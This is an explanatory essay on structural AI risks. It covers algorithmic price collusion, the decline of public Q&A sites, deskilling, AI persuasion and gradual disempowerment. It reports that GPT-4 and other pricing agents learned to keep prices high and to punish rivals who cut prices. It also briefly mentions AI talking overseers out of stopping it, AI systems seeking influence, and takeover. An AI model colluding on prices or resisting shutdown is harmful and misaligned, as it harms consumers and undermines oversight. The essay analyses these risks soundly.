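Pricing software is the clearest example, because each program does what its owner wants. Most countries forbid competitors from agreeing on prices but allow each seller to set a high price independently. Without an agreement, high prices usually don't last, because each seller can gain by undercutting the others.

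Clark and Ershov (2023), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, explain how software could keep prices high by responding faster to price cuts. Suppose two petrol stations each earn €1,000 a day at a high price. If one undercuts the other, it earns €1,800 a day until its rival responds, after which both charge a low price for ten days and earn €600 a day each. If the rival takes a week to respond, the undercutter gains 7 × 800 = €5,600 and then loses 10 × 400 = €4,000, so the price cut pays. If the rival's software responds within an hour, the undercutter gains only about €33 before losing the same €4,000. Neither station then has a reason to cut its price, which solves the sellers' collective action problem but leaves drivers paying the high price.

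*Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) tested whether simple programs would discover such a strategy by themselves. The programs used Q-learning, in which a program keeps a score for every price it could charge after every combination of last period's prices. With two sellers and 15 possible prices, each program keeps 3,375 scores. It usually charges the price with the best score, sometimes tries another at random, and updates its scores according to the profit it makes. The programs could not communicate, and nobody told them to cooperate.

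The researchers measured how far profits rose above the competitive level:

Δ = (π − π<sub>N</sub>) / (π<sub>M</sub> − π<sub>N</sub>),

where π is a seller's average profit, π<sub>N</sub> is its profit under ordinary competition, and π<sub>M</sub> is its profit if the two sellers acted as one monopolist. They tried 10,000 combinations of how fast the programs learned and how much they experimented. On average, Δ came out between 70% and 90%. When one program cut its price, the other punished it for a while, and then both gradually returned to the high price.

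To test whether the programs had learned to punish price cuts or had just failed to learn that lower prices were more profitable, the researchers removed the conditions that make punishment work. Programs with no memory of past prices could not retaliate, and they earned little extra profit. When programs gave the next period's profit only about a third as much weight as the present period's, Δ fell to 16%. This suggests that the programs had learned to punish price cuts.

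The pricing algorithms learned slowly, however. With typical settings, they took 850,000 periods to settle, or over 2,300 years at one price change a day and 19 months at one a minute. Few real markets stay the same for even 19 months, although prices began to rise much earlier than that.

### Petrol stations in Germany

Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, looked for the same effect in German petrol stations, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. Stations have to disclose their prices, but nobody publishes which of them use the software. The researchers therefore looked for sudden changes in how often a station changed its price, how fast it responded to rivals, and how it reacted to oil prices and to the weather. They counted a station as an adopter if at least two of these four behaviours changed within four weeks. About 20% of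 stations met this test, most of them around the middle of 2017.

Stations that adopted the software may differ from others in ways that also affect profits. To reduce this problem, the researchers predicted each station's adoption from the share of its brand's stations that had adopted, because a brand's headquarters may subsidise the software for all its stations regardless of local conditions. They estimated that adoption raised margins by roughly 15%. A station that had been keeping 8 cents on each litre would now keep 9.2, and a driver would pay 60 cents more to fill a 50-litre tank.

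Margins did not rise at stations without local competitors, though they should have if the software worked simply by predicting demand better. In areas with two or three stations, margins rose only if all of them adopted the software. Clark and Ershov put that rise at almost 40%, while the Marketing Science Institute gave 30% in its announcement of a talk by Ershov (MSI, 2024).

This is good evidence from a real market, though it depends on the researchers having identified the right stations. A brand that buys software may change its discounts or managers at the same time, and the method can't fully separate these effects. The researchers also don't know whether neighbouring stations used the same supplier's software. A common supplier could coordinate prices more directly, because it sees data from several competitors. *Shared Bidding Algorithms and Competition* (2026) offers some evidence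 of this from electricity markets. For the two dominant suppliers of bidding software, its estimates are inconsistent with the software serving each owner's interest alone.

### Language models that set prices

Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, replaced Q-learning with GPT-4, which needed no training period. Two copies set prices over 300 periods. Their instructions were to maximise long-run profit and didn't mention cooperation or that the competitor was a machine. The researchers ran the experiment 21 times with each of two sets of instructions.

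Prices ended above the competitive level with both versions of the instructions. They were higher with the version that repeated the importance of profit than with the one that mentioned that a lower price usually sells more. A manager could easily write either version without thinking about competition law.

The models also wrote plans for the next period, and some of these warned against price wars. The researchers rewound the simulations, replaced a model's plan with one of these warnings, and had it choose a price again. It set a substantially higher price, so the warnings were at least part of the cause of the high prices. Warnings of this kind can affect people too. In *Rule-Based Pricing Algorithms and Market Outcomes* (Hillenbrand, Normann and colleagues, 2026), volunteers designed pricing programs in a laboratory market. The features tested included warnings about price wars and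 advice from a language model, and most of them raised prices.

The two sellers in the GPT-4 experiment were unusually alike. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026) varied the sellers, using the open model DeepSeek-R1. "Patient" models had instructions to care about long-run profit.

| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient models | 22% |
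| One patient and one short-sighted model | 10% |
| Two models, one with less data about its rival | 7% |
| One patient model and one Q-learning program that keeps learning | 8% |
| Three patient models | 36% |
| Four patient models | 11% |
| Five patient models | 3% |

Prices were mostly lower when the sellers differed or there were more of them, though three sellers did better than two. A large model and a smaller one kept prices 21% above the competitive level, with the large one leading and the smaller one following.

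Small technical choices also affect prices. In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) studied markets for identical goods, where sellers have an especially strong incentive to undercut each other. Models that set a price every period, after reading the full record of past prices, could keep prices high. Models that only occasionally revised their pricing plan, using a summary of their own profits, moved towards competitive prices, as did most of the older learning programs that the researchers tested.

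Pricing algorithms may not always raise prices. *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?*, a 2025 laboratory experiment, found only limited evidence that they do when people can choose whether to use them. Participants often overrode the algorithm or undercut it, which discouraged others from adopting it. *Algorithmic Collusion of Pricing and Advertising on E-commerce Platforms* (2025) reports that prices may be lower where algorithms also bid for advertising and customers find searching slow or difficult. Cheaper advertising can reduce sellers' costs, allowing them to charge less.

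None of these high prices is an accident, since no program does anything its owner didn't want. Whether they are structural depends on the definition. Shah and colleagues call a harm structural if changing one person's behaviour would not have been enough to prevent it. By that definition, the high prices in a German town with two petrol stations are apparently not structural, because margins rose only when both stations adopted the software. But a station that held out would have given up its share of the extra profit, so the incentives that Zwetsloot and Dafoe emphasise were still present.

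### Answers that nobody else can read

Pricing software harms drivers, who never use it themselves. But when people move their questions from public websites to chatbots, the people harmed are largely the ones who use the chatbots.

Stack Overflow is a website where programmers answer each other's questions and anyone can read the answers. In 2024, Maria del Rio-Chanona, Nadzeya Laurentsyeva and Johannes Wachs compared it with similar Russian and Chinese sites, whose users had limited access to ChatGPT, and with mathematics forums, where ChatGPT was less useful at the time. Within six months of ChatGPT's release, activity on Stack Overflow had fallen by about 25% relative to the other sites. The researchers considered this a low estimate, because some people on the comparison sites probably used ChatGPT too.

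Posts by experienced users fell about as much as posts by new ones, and readers' votes showed no clear change in quality. This suggests that the site lost more than beginners' questions that others had already answered. The comparison isn't perfect, since the war in Ukraine also disrupted the lives of many Russian-speaking programmers in 2022.

The decline has continued. Stack Overflow received roughly 100,000 new questions in November 2022, about 25,000 in December 2024 and fewer than 5,000 in December 2025. AI is not the only cause. The site had been losing activity before ChatGPT, many users disliked its strict moderators, and it already had answers to the common questions, so people had less need to ask new ones. Gordon Burtch, Dokyun Lee and Zhichen Chen also found no comparable decline in programming communities on Reddit. They suggested that people stayed there partly for the company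 of other users.

Publishers face a similar problem when search engines answer questions directly, because people may not go on to visit their sites. The Pew Research Center tracked the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025. They clicked on an ordinary search result in 8% of searches that showed an AI summary and 15% of those that did not. The summaries may not explain the whole difference, since this was not an experiment and the questions that produce a summary may be ones that people can settle without clicking. Google said that year that the total number of clicks it sent to websites had stayed relatively stable, but the Wikimedia Foundation reported that human visits to Wikipedia had fallen by about 8% in a year, and blamed AI summaries and social media.

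Nobody has measured what later readers lost, or compared it with the time chatbots saved. A shortage of public answers may matter most for new software, because old forum posts and models trained on them don't cover it. AI companies can learn from their users' private conversations instead, but then the knowledge belongs to the company.

If these losses outweigh the gains, the harm is structural in nearly every sense. It occurs even though the chatbot answers correctly, and one programmer returning to the forum would change almost nothing. A publisher that keeps its articles out of AI summaries may only send readers to its competitors.

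### Skills that people stop practising

Doctors use colonoscopy, a camera examination of the bowel, to find adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. AI software can mark suspicious spots on the video. In a 2025 study, Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues examined how well doctors in Poland performed without the software after getting used to it.

Four centres introduced the AI software at the end of 2021. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before and the three months after. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. They found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients before the software was introduced (28.4%) and in 145 of 648 afterwards (22.4%). The difference was statistically significant, and it remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex.

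Loss of skill is one explanation, but the study was observational and other things had changed. The doctors did 1,382 examinations in the second period, including those with AI, 74% more than in the first, so they may have been more tired or rushed. With the software on, they found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, below the 28.4% they had found without it in the first period. Chance could explain that gap. If it is real, it suggests that something besides lack of practice had made examinations worse, unless the software was adding very little.

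In other studies, AI improved detection considerably. A 2023 analysis by Cesare Hassan and colleagues combined 21 randomised trials and found that doctors detected adenomas in 44% of patients with AI and 36% without. Suppose the software raises the detection rate by 8 percentage points when it is on, but doctors who are used to it detect 6 points less when it is off. Patients as a group then benefit as long as doctors use it in more than 43% of colonoscopies.

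Trials with learners provide better evidence about cause and effect. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues gave some of nearly 1,000 Turkish secondary-school pupils an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot while they practised mathematics. Compared with pupils who had no chatbot, they did 48% better on the practice problems but 17% worse on a later exam that everyone took without one. A version that gave hints instead of answers largely removed the harm. In a 2026 trial at Anthropic, Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin asked 52 programmers to learn an unfamiliar software library. Those with an AI assistant scored 50% on a quiz afterwards, compared with 67% for those without, and were not significantly faster.

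Yet in a trial at Harvard, Gregory Kestin and colleagues found that physics students learned more, in less time, from a carefully designed AI tutor than in a class built around active exercises. People seem to miss out on practice when a tool does the work for them, so they can learn from one that makes them do the work themselves.

This is the weakest of the four cases for calling the harm structural, because the user bears much of the loss and a hospital could protect its doctors' skills by switching the software off one day a week. The case is stronger when the person who gains isn't the one who loses. A company that wants code finished this week has little reason to train a junior programmer who will probably work for someone else in five years, especially if its competitors aren't training any. Pilditch argues, without measuring the effect, that such losses can reinforce themselves when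 organisations use AI for difficult planning. In his account, mistakes are hard to see, so people trust the AI too much and check it less, and with less practice they become worse at checking.

### Persuasion by volume

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with increasingly skilled human persuaders. Volunteers rated their agreement with a British policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text message with a human or an AI without being told which, and then rated their agreement again. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. The table shows how far each kind of persuader moved opinions compared with a non-political chat.

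| Persuader | Change in agreement, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI (average of the first two studies) | 13.9 |

The debaters included four world champions, who could prepare in advance and win up to £1,000. In a separate study, people could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. AI raised the average donation by 21 pence and canvassers raised it by about 7, although the canvassers' firm had spent years collecting for that charity.

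The AI seems to have won largely by writing more. It wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 in about a minute and a half. When it had to write as briefly and slowly as a debater, it did no better than the coached debaters. The limits also cut its checkable claims from about 37 per conversation to 12. Text chat may have given the AI an advantage, since the humans couldn't paste in prepared answers or type while waiting for a reply, and canvassers usually work by talking.

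False claims were about as persuasive as true ones, and people whose partner made more false claims were hardly more likely to think that it had lied or made things up. This creates a structural problem, because a charity or campaign gains by producing more claims, while checking them costs money and wins over few extra people. Once one side uses AI, its rivals have a reason to do the same, and everyone else receives more arguments than they can check. A campaign that lies deliberately is misusing AI, and a made-up statistic that the campaign didn't want is an accident, but the number of claims can grow without either.

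The persuasive effects fade. When the researchers contacted people again in September 2026, typically ten months after their conversation, AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had dropped from 7.3 points to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero. In the donation study, neither AI nor the human persuaders had a detectable effect on a new donation four and a half months later.

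Few people outside experiments spend 14 minutes discussing a policy with a chatbot run by a stranger. Hackenburg and colleagues note that how many people a message reaches may matter more than how persuasive it is. Earlier research found that single political advertisements have small effects. Some uses of AI may be beneficial. Lennart Luettgau and colleagues found that talking to a chatbot increased people's political knowledge about as much as searching the internet did. These findings don't settle whether people end up trusting less of what they read, because the persuasion experiments measured changes of opinion on particular policies.

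### From small harms to a catastrophe

The persuasion experiments are the largest and best controlled of these studies, but they are also the furthest from showing a shared harm. The German petrol study gives weaker evidence of cause, but it measures a real-market cost to customers who had no say in the software. The fall in public questions is easy to see, though nobody knows how much of it AI caused or whether people are worse off. The evidence on professional skills is the thinnest, consisting of a few months of data from one country and some short trials with learners.

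Shah and colleagues count harm as severe only if an incident is large enough to significantly harm humanity, and none of the four cases comes close today. High prices are probably the furthest from that threshold, because they mostly cost people money and a competition authority can act once it finds them. The loss of public answers could slow research and repairs for years, but people would have time to notice and could pay experts to write new ones.

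If people lose the skills to work without software, its failure could do sudden damage. In 2009, the autopilot of an Air France airliner disconnected over the Atlantic, the crew lost control, and all 228 people on board died. French investigators recommended more training in flying by hand at high altitude. A much larger disaster would require many hospitals or power companies to depend on the same software, lose it at the same time, and have too few people left who could manage without it.

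AI persuasion could do harm slowly if people consult AI so often that its influence never has time to fade. Hackenburg and colleagues say that researchers still need to test whether repeated conversations have this effect. Persuasion also has, in principle, the most direct path to catastrophe, because a misaligned system could talk its overseers out of stopping it, but that would be a failure of alignment rather than a harm from ordinary use.

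## The gradual loss of human influence over institutions

Some researchers think that ordinary use of AI could end in catastrophe even if no system deceives its overseers or seizes power. Jan Kulveit, David Krueger and four co-authors published the best-known version of this argument in 2025. They call the danger gradual disempowerment, a slow loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces people in them. They think the loss could be permanent and might lead to human extinction.

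### Why institutions serve people

Kulveit and colleagues start by asking why large institutions treat people as well as they do. People deliberately exert some control over institutions by voting, suing and choosing what to buy. Institutions also depend on people's work, which gives them a reason to keep people healthy, educated and reasonably content. A company that treats its staff badly enough loses them. The US federal government gets more than four fifths of its revenue from income and payroll taxes, so it loses money when people can't find jobs. Rulers also need soldiers who will follow orders. When the Romanian army changed sides in December 1989, Nicolae Ceaușescu's government fell within hours.

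Culture depends on people too, because a song or a political idea lasts only if people repeat it. A belief that ruins everyone who holds it tends to die out with them. This check on harmful beliefs would be weaker if AI systems wrote most of what people read and passed ideas to other AI systems.

Kulveit and colleagues next argue that AI can replace this participation. They are worried about AI that can do nearly everything people do at work, including running the company. When earlier machines took over some tasks, people moved to others, but this kind of AI would leave few jobs to move to.

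Competition rewards institutions that replace people with AI. Suppose companies run mainly by people grow by 5% a year, companies run mainly by AI grow by 25%, and the AI-run companies start with 5% of the market. The AI-run companies will have half the market after about 17 years and 90% after about 30. This happens even if no manager at the human-run companies ever hands a decision to AI.

When people lose influence in one domain, they find it harder to resist losing it in others. People without wages have less money for newspapers and political campaigns. A government that taxes AI companies instead of workers has a reason to protect those companies, and media written by AI may persuade voters that the loss of influence is not a problem. The loss may be irreversible, because people who later want their influence back will have to regain it without the wages, skills and votes it used to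 come from.

A reader can accept some of these five steps and reject others. Someone who thinks each step is 80% likely, given the ones before it, should think the conclusion is about 33% likely (0.8⁵).

### When every system obeys

People can lose influence over an institution even when its AI systems do what they are told. Suppose a bank uses AI to approve loans, and the AI does exactly what the bank's managers ask. The managers ask for higher profits because the shareholders would otherwise replace them, and those shareholders include pension funds whose own managers are competing for customers. Each of them gets what they asked for. If the AI makes better loans without human review, the bank drops the review, while any bank that keeps it pays more for slower decisions.

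Most powerful AI systems will probably work for organisations, such as banks, rather than for individuals. An AI that obeys an organisation is only as good for people as the organisation is, and the organisation may be good for people partly because it needs them.

In this story, someone can still give the AI a different order. A bank manager could restore the human review tomorrow, but would probably lose customers. This is a collective action problem like the one between the two AI developers, except that each competitor gives up a human role instead of a safety test.

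### Earlier versions of the argument

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, described a slow loss of control in *What failure looks like* (2019). He expected AI to become much better at achieving goals that people can measure than goals they can't. A police force might use it to reduce the number of reported crimes, which is easier to measure than safety. The number could fall because there is less crime or because victims find it harder to report. In Christiano's scenario, society eventually pursues its measurable goals so effectively that people can no longer steer it towards what they care about. People may also be getting richer, so even the well-informed disagree about whether anything is wrong. The second half of the piece describes AI systems that seek influence for themselves, a more familiar kind of misalignment.

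In 2021, Andrew Critch, another AI safety researcher, put even less emphasis on misbehaving systems. He wrote about "robust agent-agnostic processes", which continue in much the same way whichever agents take part. In his main story, the "production web", companies automate their management and increasingly trade with each other. Their growing market share is one of these processes, since replacing one manager with another would hardly change it. The companies can do without human customers, contrary to a common objection, because a mine can sell to a chip factory that sells to a data centre that runs the mine. Boards approve because profits are good, although they can no longer follow what the companies do. Eventually, the companies use up resources that people need to live, such as farmland and drinking water.

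Dafoe calls it "value erosion" when competition makes people give up safety, or anything else they value, to improve performance. His other possible examples were privacy, relative equality and markets without monopolies. A reader replied that privacy is a poor example because governments, which face less competition, caused much of the loss, and the rest came from consumers giving up privacy for better or cheaper services.

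Governments can sometimes stop competition from eroding values. British mill owners in the 1830s profited from employing young children, but Parliament restricted the practice in 1833. Value erosion is harder to stop when the competitors are states, or when a state has come to depend on the companies it regulates.

The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh (2025) distinguishes two kinds of existential risk. A decisive risk is a sudden, overwhelming event, such as a superintelligent system taking control. An accumulative risk builds up through smaller harms that weaken society until it collapses from a shock it would once have survived. *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) lists the harms in Kasirzadeh's main scenario as manipulation, threats to digital and biological security, surveillance and loss of trust, economic disruption, and violations of rights.

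Several of these harms involve misuse, so an accumulative risk need not be purely structural. It also ends differently from gradual disempowerment. Institutions break down in Kasirzadeh's scenario, whereas in that of Kulveit and colleagues they may work better than ever but serve somebody or something else. Both outcomes can be existential catastrophes, a term *The AI Risk Spectrum* also applies to permanent losses that everybody survives.

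### Are employers replacing people?

The argument depends on AI replacing most human work. The evidence so far concerns a much smaller change, a decline in hiring of young people for certain jobs.

Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen studied payroll records covering 3.5 to 5 million American employees a month, up to June 2026, in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2026). They ranked occupations by how much of the work language models could in principle do or speed up. Total employment in their sample had grown by about 6% since November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT. Employment had grown by about 4% even in the most exposed fifth of occupations.

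Employment among workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and rose by about 10% in the other three. Young people's employment in the exposed occupations was therefore about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the rest (0.89/1.10 = 0.81). Older workers showed no comparable gap. The decline came mostly from employers hiring fewer young people rather than dismissing more of them, and it was concentrated in occupations where people used AI to do tasks for them rather than to help them with their own work.

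Remote work could explain much of this decline. In *The Broken Ladder*, Lambert and Schindler (2026) examined 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia between 2017 and 2025. They point out that the jobs people can do from home are largely the ones AI can help with. A financial analyst ranks high on both measures and a carpenter ranks low. New graduates are also harder to train and supervise when they work from home, so employers who allow remote work may prefer experienced staff.

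Lambert and Schindler first estimated the effects of AI and remote work separately. The share of new hires going to junior workers fell by about five percentage points by 2025 in occupations much more exposed to AI (by two standard deviations), and by about the same amount in those much more exposed to remote work. When they included both in the same model, the effect of remote work remained, but the effect of AI shrank sharply and was often statistically indistinguishable from zero.

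The timing also supports them. *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI* notes that junior hiring started to fall in early 2022, and the junior share of new hires was already about five percentage points below its 2019 level when ChatGPT came out. *Remote Work Leaves Younger Workers Sidelined* (2026), published on the Federal Reserve Bank of New York's blog Liberty Street Economics, attributes 64% of the recent rise in unemployment among young graduates to remote work.

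Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested this explanation with Lambert and Schindler's own measure of remote work. The table shows how much worse young workers' employment did in the most exposed fifth of occupations than in the least exposed fifth, after adjusting for other differences between occupations.

| Adjusted for | Gap, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 17.9 |
| Exposure to interest rates | 17.8 |
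| Remote work | 15.2 |
| Share of workers with degrees | 9.1 |
| All three | 8.0 |

Remote work explains little of the gap here, and education explains about half. With all three adjustments, the remaining gap could be due to chance. But adjusting for education may hide a real effect, since AI may replace the kind of knowledge people learn at university. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also found that exposed and unexposed occupations had already diverged at times before ChatGPT, and they do not claim to have measured AI's causal effect.

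The two teams may disagree partly because they measured different things. Lambert and Schindler compared junior with senior hires, and their data end in 2025. Brynjolfsson and colleagues counted everyone employed by one payroll company's clients, and the gap they found was still growing in 2026.

Other evidence makes it hard to blame AI alone. The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* reports that unemployment rose among young people both with and without degrees, although graduates are much more likely to work in jobs exposed to AI. NPR's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder to get a job* (2026) cites a study of more than 21,000 American companies, in which entry-level employment grew 12% over two years at those that invested most in AI. That doesn't show that AI creates such jobs, because a growing company can afford both new software and new staff.

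The absence of widespread job losses is the most important of these findings for gradual disempowerment. Employers still want experienced workers, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that even in the affected occupations, employers had adjusted headcount rather than base pay. If human work were losing its value in general, pay should fall for workers of every age. The present data could reflect the early stages of such a change or a temporary slump in graduate hiring.

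### Who leads the work

People can lose influence while keeping their jobs if AI makes more of the decisions. AI developers are a natural place to look for this because they get new models first and know best how to use them.

In September 2026, Anthropic published an index of how much of its own AI research and development its model Claude "leads". It put the share at under 1% in February and 26% in August, with people still supervising the work.

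Anthropic acknowledged that it used its own models to make these ratings. A model may misjudge whether it or a colleague led a project, and if a newer model rates AI's contribution more highly than an older one would, some of the increase could come from the change of rater. Outside researchers could check this by rating a sample of projects without knowing which month each came from. Anthropic might also benefit from a high number because it advertises the company's product, though it could also invite regulation.

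Even if the index is accurate, leading 26% of the work is different from having 26% of the influence. People at Anthropic can still decide what the company should build and stop a project they dislike. How much influence that authority gives them depends on how closely they can check the work. Suppose a manager has five hours a day to review proposals. If she gets ten, she can spend half an hour on each. If AI sends her 300, she has one minute for each. She can still reject any of them, but she will approve most because she has no time to find their flaws.

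The index is therefore good evidence that delegation can grow quickly where people want it to. It is weak evidence about the rest of the economy, because places like hospitals and tax offices have older software, stricter rules and staff who are less enthusiastic about delegating.

### What oil states can tell us

No modern state has run without human labour, but some have run on oil revenue, which a few thousand workers can produce. If governments grant rights partly because they need their citizens' taxes, oil states should be less democratic.

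In a 2001 study of 113 states between 1971 and 1997, the political scientist Michael Ross found that those more reliant on oil exports tended to be less democratic, even after he allowed for differences such as income and religion. He suggested that oil revenue lets governments keep taxes low, buy support, and fund police and soldiers. Many Gulf monarchies fit this pattern, providing free health care and public jobs to citizens who cannot vote them out.

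Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo objected in 2011 that such comparisons confuse the effect of oil with the effects of other differences between countries. Saudi Arabia might have been a monarchy even without oil. Haber and Menaldo followed individual countries over time, in some cases from 1800, and found no general tendency for a country to become less democratic as it earned more from oil and minerals. Jørgen Juel Andersen and Ross replied in 2014 that the effect depended on the period. Foreign companies took much of the profit until the 1970s, when many governments seized control of their oil. Using the same data, Andersen and Ross found that oil had made it harder for countries to become democratic since then.

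If Andersen and Ross are right, the outcome depends on who receives the money. A government that owned the most profitable AI systems would resemble an oil state after the 1970s. One that had to tax many private companies would not, though it might come to depend on those companies instead.

Norway shows that oil need not destroy an established democracy. Its people had been voting for generations when it discovered large amounts of oil in 1969, and it remains one of the most democratic countries in the world. This is encouraging for the United States and Europe, because most of the oil states that worry political scientists were never democracies. But Norway still taxes wages and needs Norwegians to staff its army and ministries. Oil revenue can replace only the taxes citizens pay, while AI might also replace the police officers who could refuse to fire on a crowd.

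That second kind of dependence may be more important. Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson argued in 2000 that Western European elites extended the vote in the nineteenth century mainly to prevent revolution. On this account, people won rights because they could revolt as well as because they were useful, and automating police and armies would threaten those rights more than unemployment would.

### Would an honest assistant warn people?

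In an online discussion that shares the title of the paper *Gradual Disempowerment*, one commenter doubts that the scenario is plausible once alignment is solved. The commenter argues that if developers can make AI that does what its user wants, at no extra cost, people could ask it whether they were losing influence over their institutions, and it would tell them and suggest what to do. Christiano had made a similar argument in reply to an earlier post. He suggested that if people end up powerless although their assistants could have prevented it, the assistants can't have been well aligned.

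Another commenter replied that people want conflicting things. An assistant can order a smoker's cigarettes for thirty years, exactly as instructed, and the smoker may still die of lung cancer. Similarly, a user who wants lower prices and no lectures about politics may get both. The commenter used the phrase "Law of Conservation of Wisdom" to mean that an assistant doesn't create wisdom by satisfying unwise preferences. A developer could build an assistant that tries to make its users wiser, but it would steer people as well as obey them.

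A warning may also fail to solve a collective action problem, since it would not have helped the two developers in the original payoff table. An assistant's advice helps more when the problem is trust, as in a stag hunt, or when assistants can help people negotiate a binding agreement and check that others keep it.

Humans may keep some influence even if only some people listen to their AI assistants' advice. In a passage quoted in the discussion, Christiano considers a misaligned AI that has 1% of the world's resources and spends all of them on influencing the long-term future, while people own the other 99% and spend a tenth of it that way. The AI then does 1/(1 + 9.9), or about 9%, of the spending. That is nine times its share of the resources, but people still do the other 91%. One commenter applied this to advice. If only 1% of people listened to their assistants, the remaining human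 influence might be a hundredth of what it could have been, but it would not disappear, although the other 99% of people might not share in it.

A participant in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, another online discussion, thinks a stronger property, corrigibility, would solve the problem. A corrigible AI system is roughly one that helps people correct it or shut it down. Such systems would at least make it technically possible to reverse a mistake. But the bank from earlier could still lose customers by reversing one, and another participant argued that no one would know what to do even if the technical work succeeded.

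### Votes, shares and dividends

Unlike horses, people can own land and vote, and nothing in the economics of AI removes those rights by itself. This difference weakens the popular comparison between horses and people in an automated economy. The number of horses and mules in the United States fell from about 26 million around 1920 to about 3 million by 1960 because tractors and cars replaced them.

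A commenter in the *Gradual Disempowerment* discussion raised what may be the hardest objection to answer. The commenter argued that if AI runs the companies, shareholders still own them and receive the profits, much as they do today without understanding what the companies are doing. If a government let its people starve while it built monuments to AI, a rival politician could win easily by promising to stop. The commenter asked at which step the shareholders lost their money or the politicians lost interest in winning. Without such a step, the likely outcome is that a few people become extremely powerful, which is bad but different from all humans losing control.

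One of the paper's authors replied that ownership already gives people less control than it seems to, because shareholders have little idea what their companies do and many chief executives understand only part of it. The author mostly accepted the commenter's assumptions but thought serious disempowerment could happen without any of them failing completely. The author expected legal rights for AI systems to be the first weak point. If an AI system could own property, its share of the economy could grow without any human shareholder.

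For most people, the difference between the two outcomes matters less than it sounds. The richest tenth of American households own nearly nine tenths of all household-held shares. A person who has no shares, and whose work nobody needs, has little economic influence whether the owners are human or not, so that person's vote becomes much more important.

Voters could demand a share of the profits. Suppose AI raises a country's output from 100 to 500, while the part that goes to workers falls from 60 to 50. A 10% tax on the other 450 would raise 45, and giving that to workers would bring their total to 95. Redistribution can easily replace lost wages if the economy grows enough.

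It is less clear that a dividend can replace the bargaining power that comes with a wage. Citizens can't put pressure on a government by refusing a dividend the way workers put pressure on an employer by striking, because refusing it saves the government money. Since 1982, Alaska has paid its residents a yearly dividend from a fund built on oil revenue. In 2016, after oil prices had fallen, the governor cut it roughly in half, and the state's supreme court upheld the cut. Voters were angry, and his successor campaigned on restoring the full amount. So elections gave residents some protection even though they had nothing to withhold. The oil studies leave open whether elections would still protect people in a state that no longer needed its citizens for anything.

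### Would people resist?

In one of the few published critiques, Jedlička instead argues that both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit et al. treat technology as the main force in history and people as passive. Their scenarios contain feedback that makes things worse, as when lost wages lead to lost political influence, but none that makes things better. He expects people to notice what is happening, disagree about what it means, and organise for and against it.

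Jedlička also thinks that the expectation of powerful AI could disrupt society before the technology does. If enough customers believe that a bank will fail, they withdraw their money and it fails, even if it was sound. Similarly, if enough people believe that AI will make them powerless, they may strike or vote for radical parties while they still have jobs. He calls such a sudden break a "social singularity". It could slow AI down, speed it up, or lead to a conflict that leaves everyone worse off.

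This is a good reason to doubt that the loss of influence would be smooth, but a weaker reason to doubt that it could happen. Jedlička cites the historian Alex Roland, who wrote that technology opens a door but people decide whether to go through it. In the kind of process Critch describes, once a few companies or states go through, the rest must follow or fall behind. Resistance also works best early, because strikes depend on employers needing workers. Young programmers who were never hired can't strike, and a movement that begins only after most jobs have gone has lost its strongest form of pressure.

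Jedlička's criticism most affects the growth calculation for automated companies, which was based on them growing by 25% a year for 30 years without anyone intervening. If voters notice after ten years, when these companies have about 23% of the market, and impose a tax that reduces their growth to 5%, their share stays at that level. Voters could act in time if they saw the problem, agreed on a response and still controlled a state that could enforce it.

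### Whether the argument needs misalignment

If AI systems remain obedient, some people must be giving the orders. Several critics conclude that the scenario is either a concentration of power among those people or, if nobody is in charge, ordinary misalignment that developed slowly. A commenter in the *Gradual Disempowerment* discussion worries about powerful people using AI to seize control, but considers this a separate problem with different remedies. For example, ensuring that no small group can secretly command the most capable systems helps against a coup, but does little to stop thousands of companies from openly replacing their managers with AI.

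A third possibility is that people give orders but have little choice about which ones to give. The ministers of 1914 were in this position even though their railways ran as ordered. An executive is in a similar position if the company must automate or go bankrupt and the government must allow it or fall behind rival countries. How often competition is this strict is an empirical question, but the pauses of 2026 suggest that AI companies, at least, still have some choice.

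The critics have a stronger case about the final stage, in which humans lose all influence. Competition could plausibly remove most people's influence, but it is less clear why the last owners and officials would let their own companies starve them. For human influence to disappear entirely, AI systems would probably have to acquire property or authority of their own, or stop obeying. One commenter who takes the danger very seriously put the chance of "something in the ballpark" of gradual disempowerment, extreme concentration of power and the loss of democracy at about 40%. That is a personal guess, and it covers outcomes that the critics would count separately.

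The author who replied in the discussion was interested in gradual disempowerment partly because it makes an AI takeover more likely, as races between developers do. On this view, it is a risk factor that matters even if it never eliminates human influence by itself. For example, a government that already relies on AI for revenue, advice and policing would find it hard to switch off a system it had begun to distrust.

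## Whether structural risk should be a separate class

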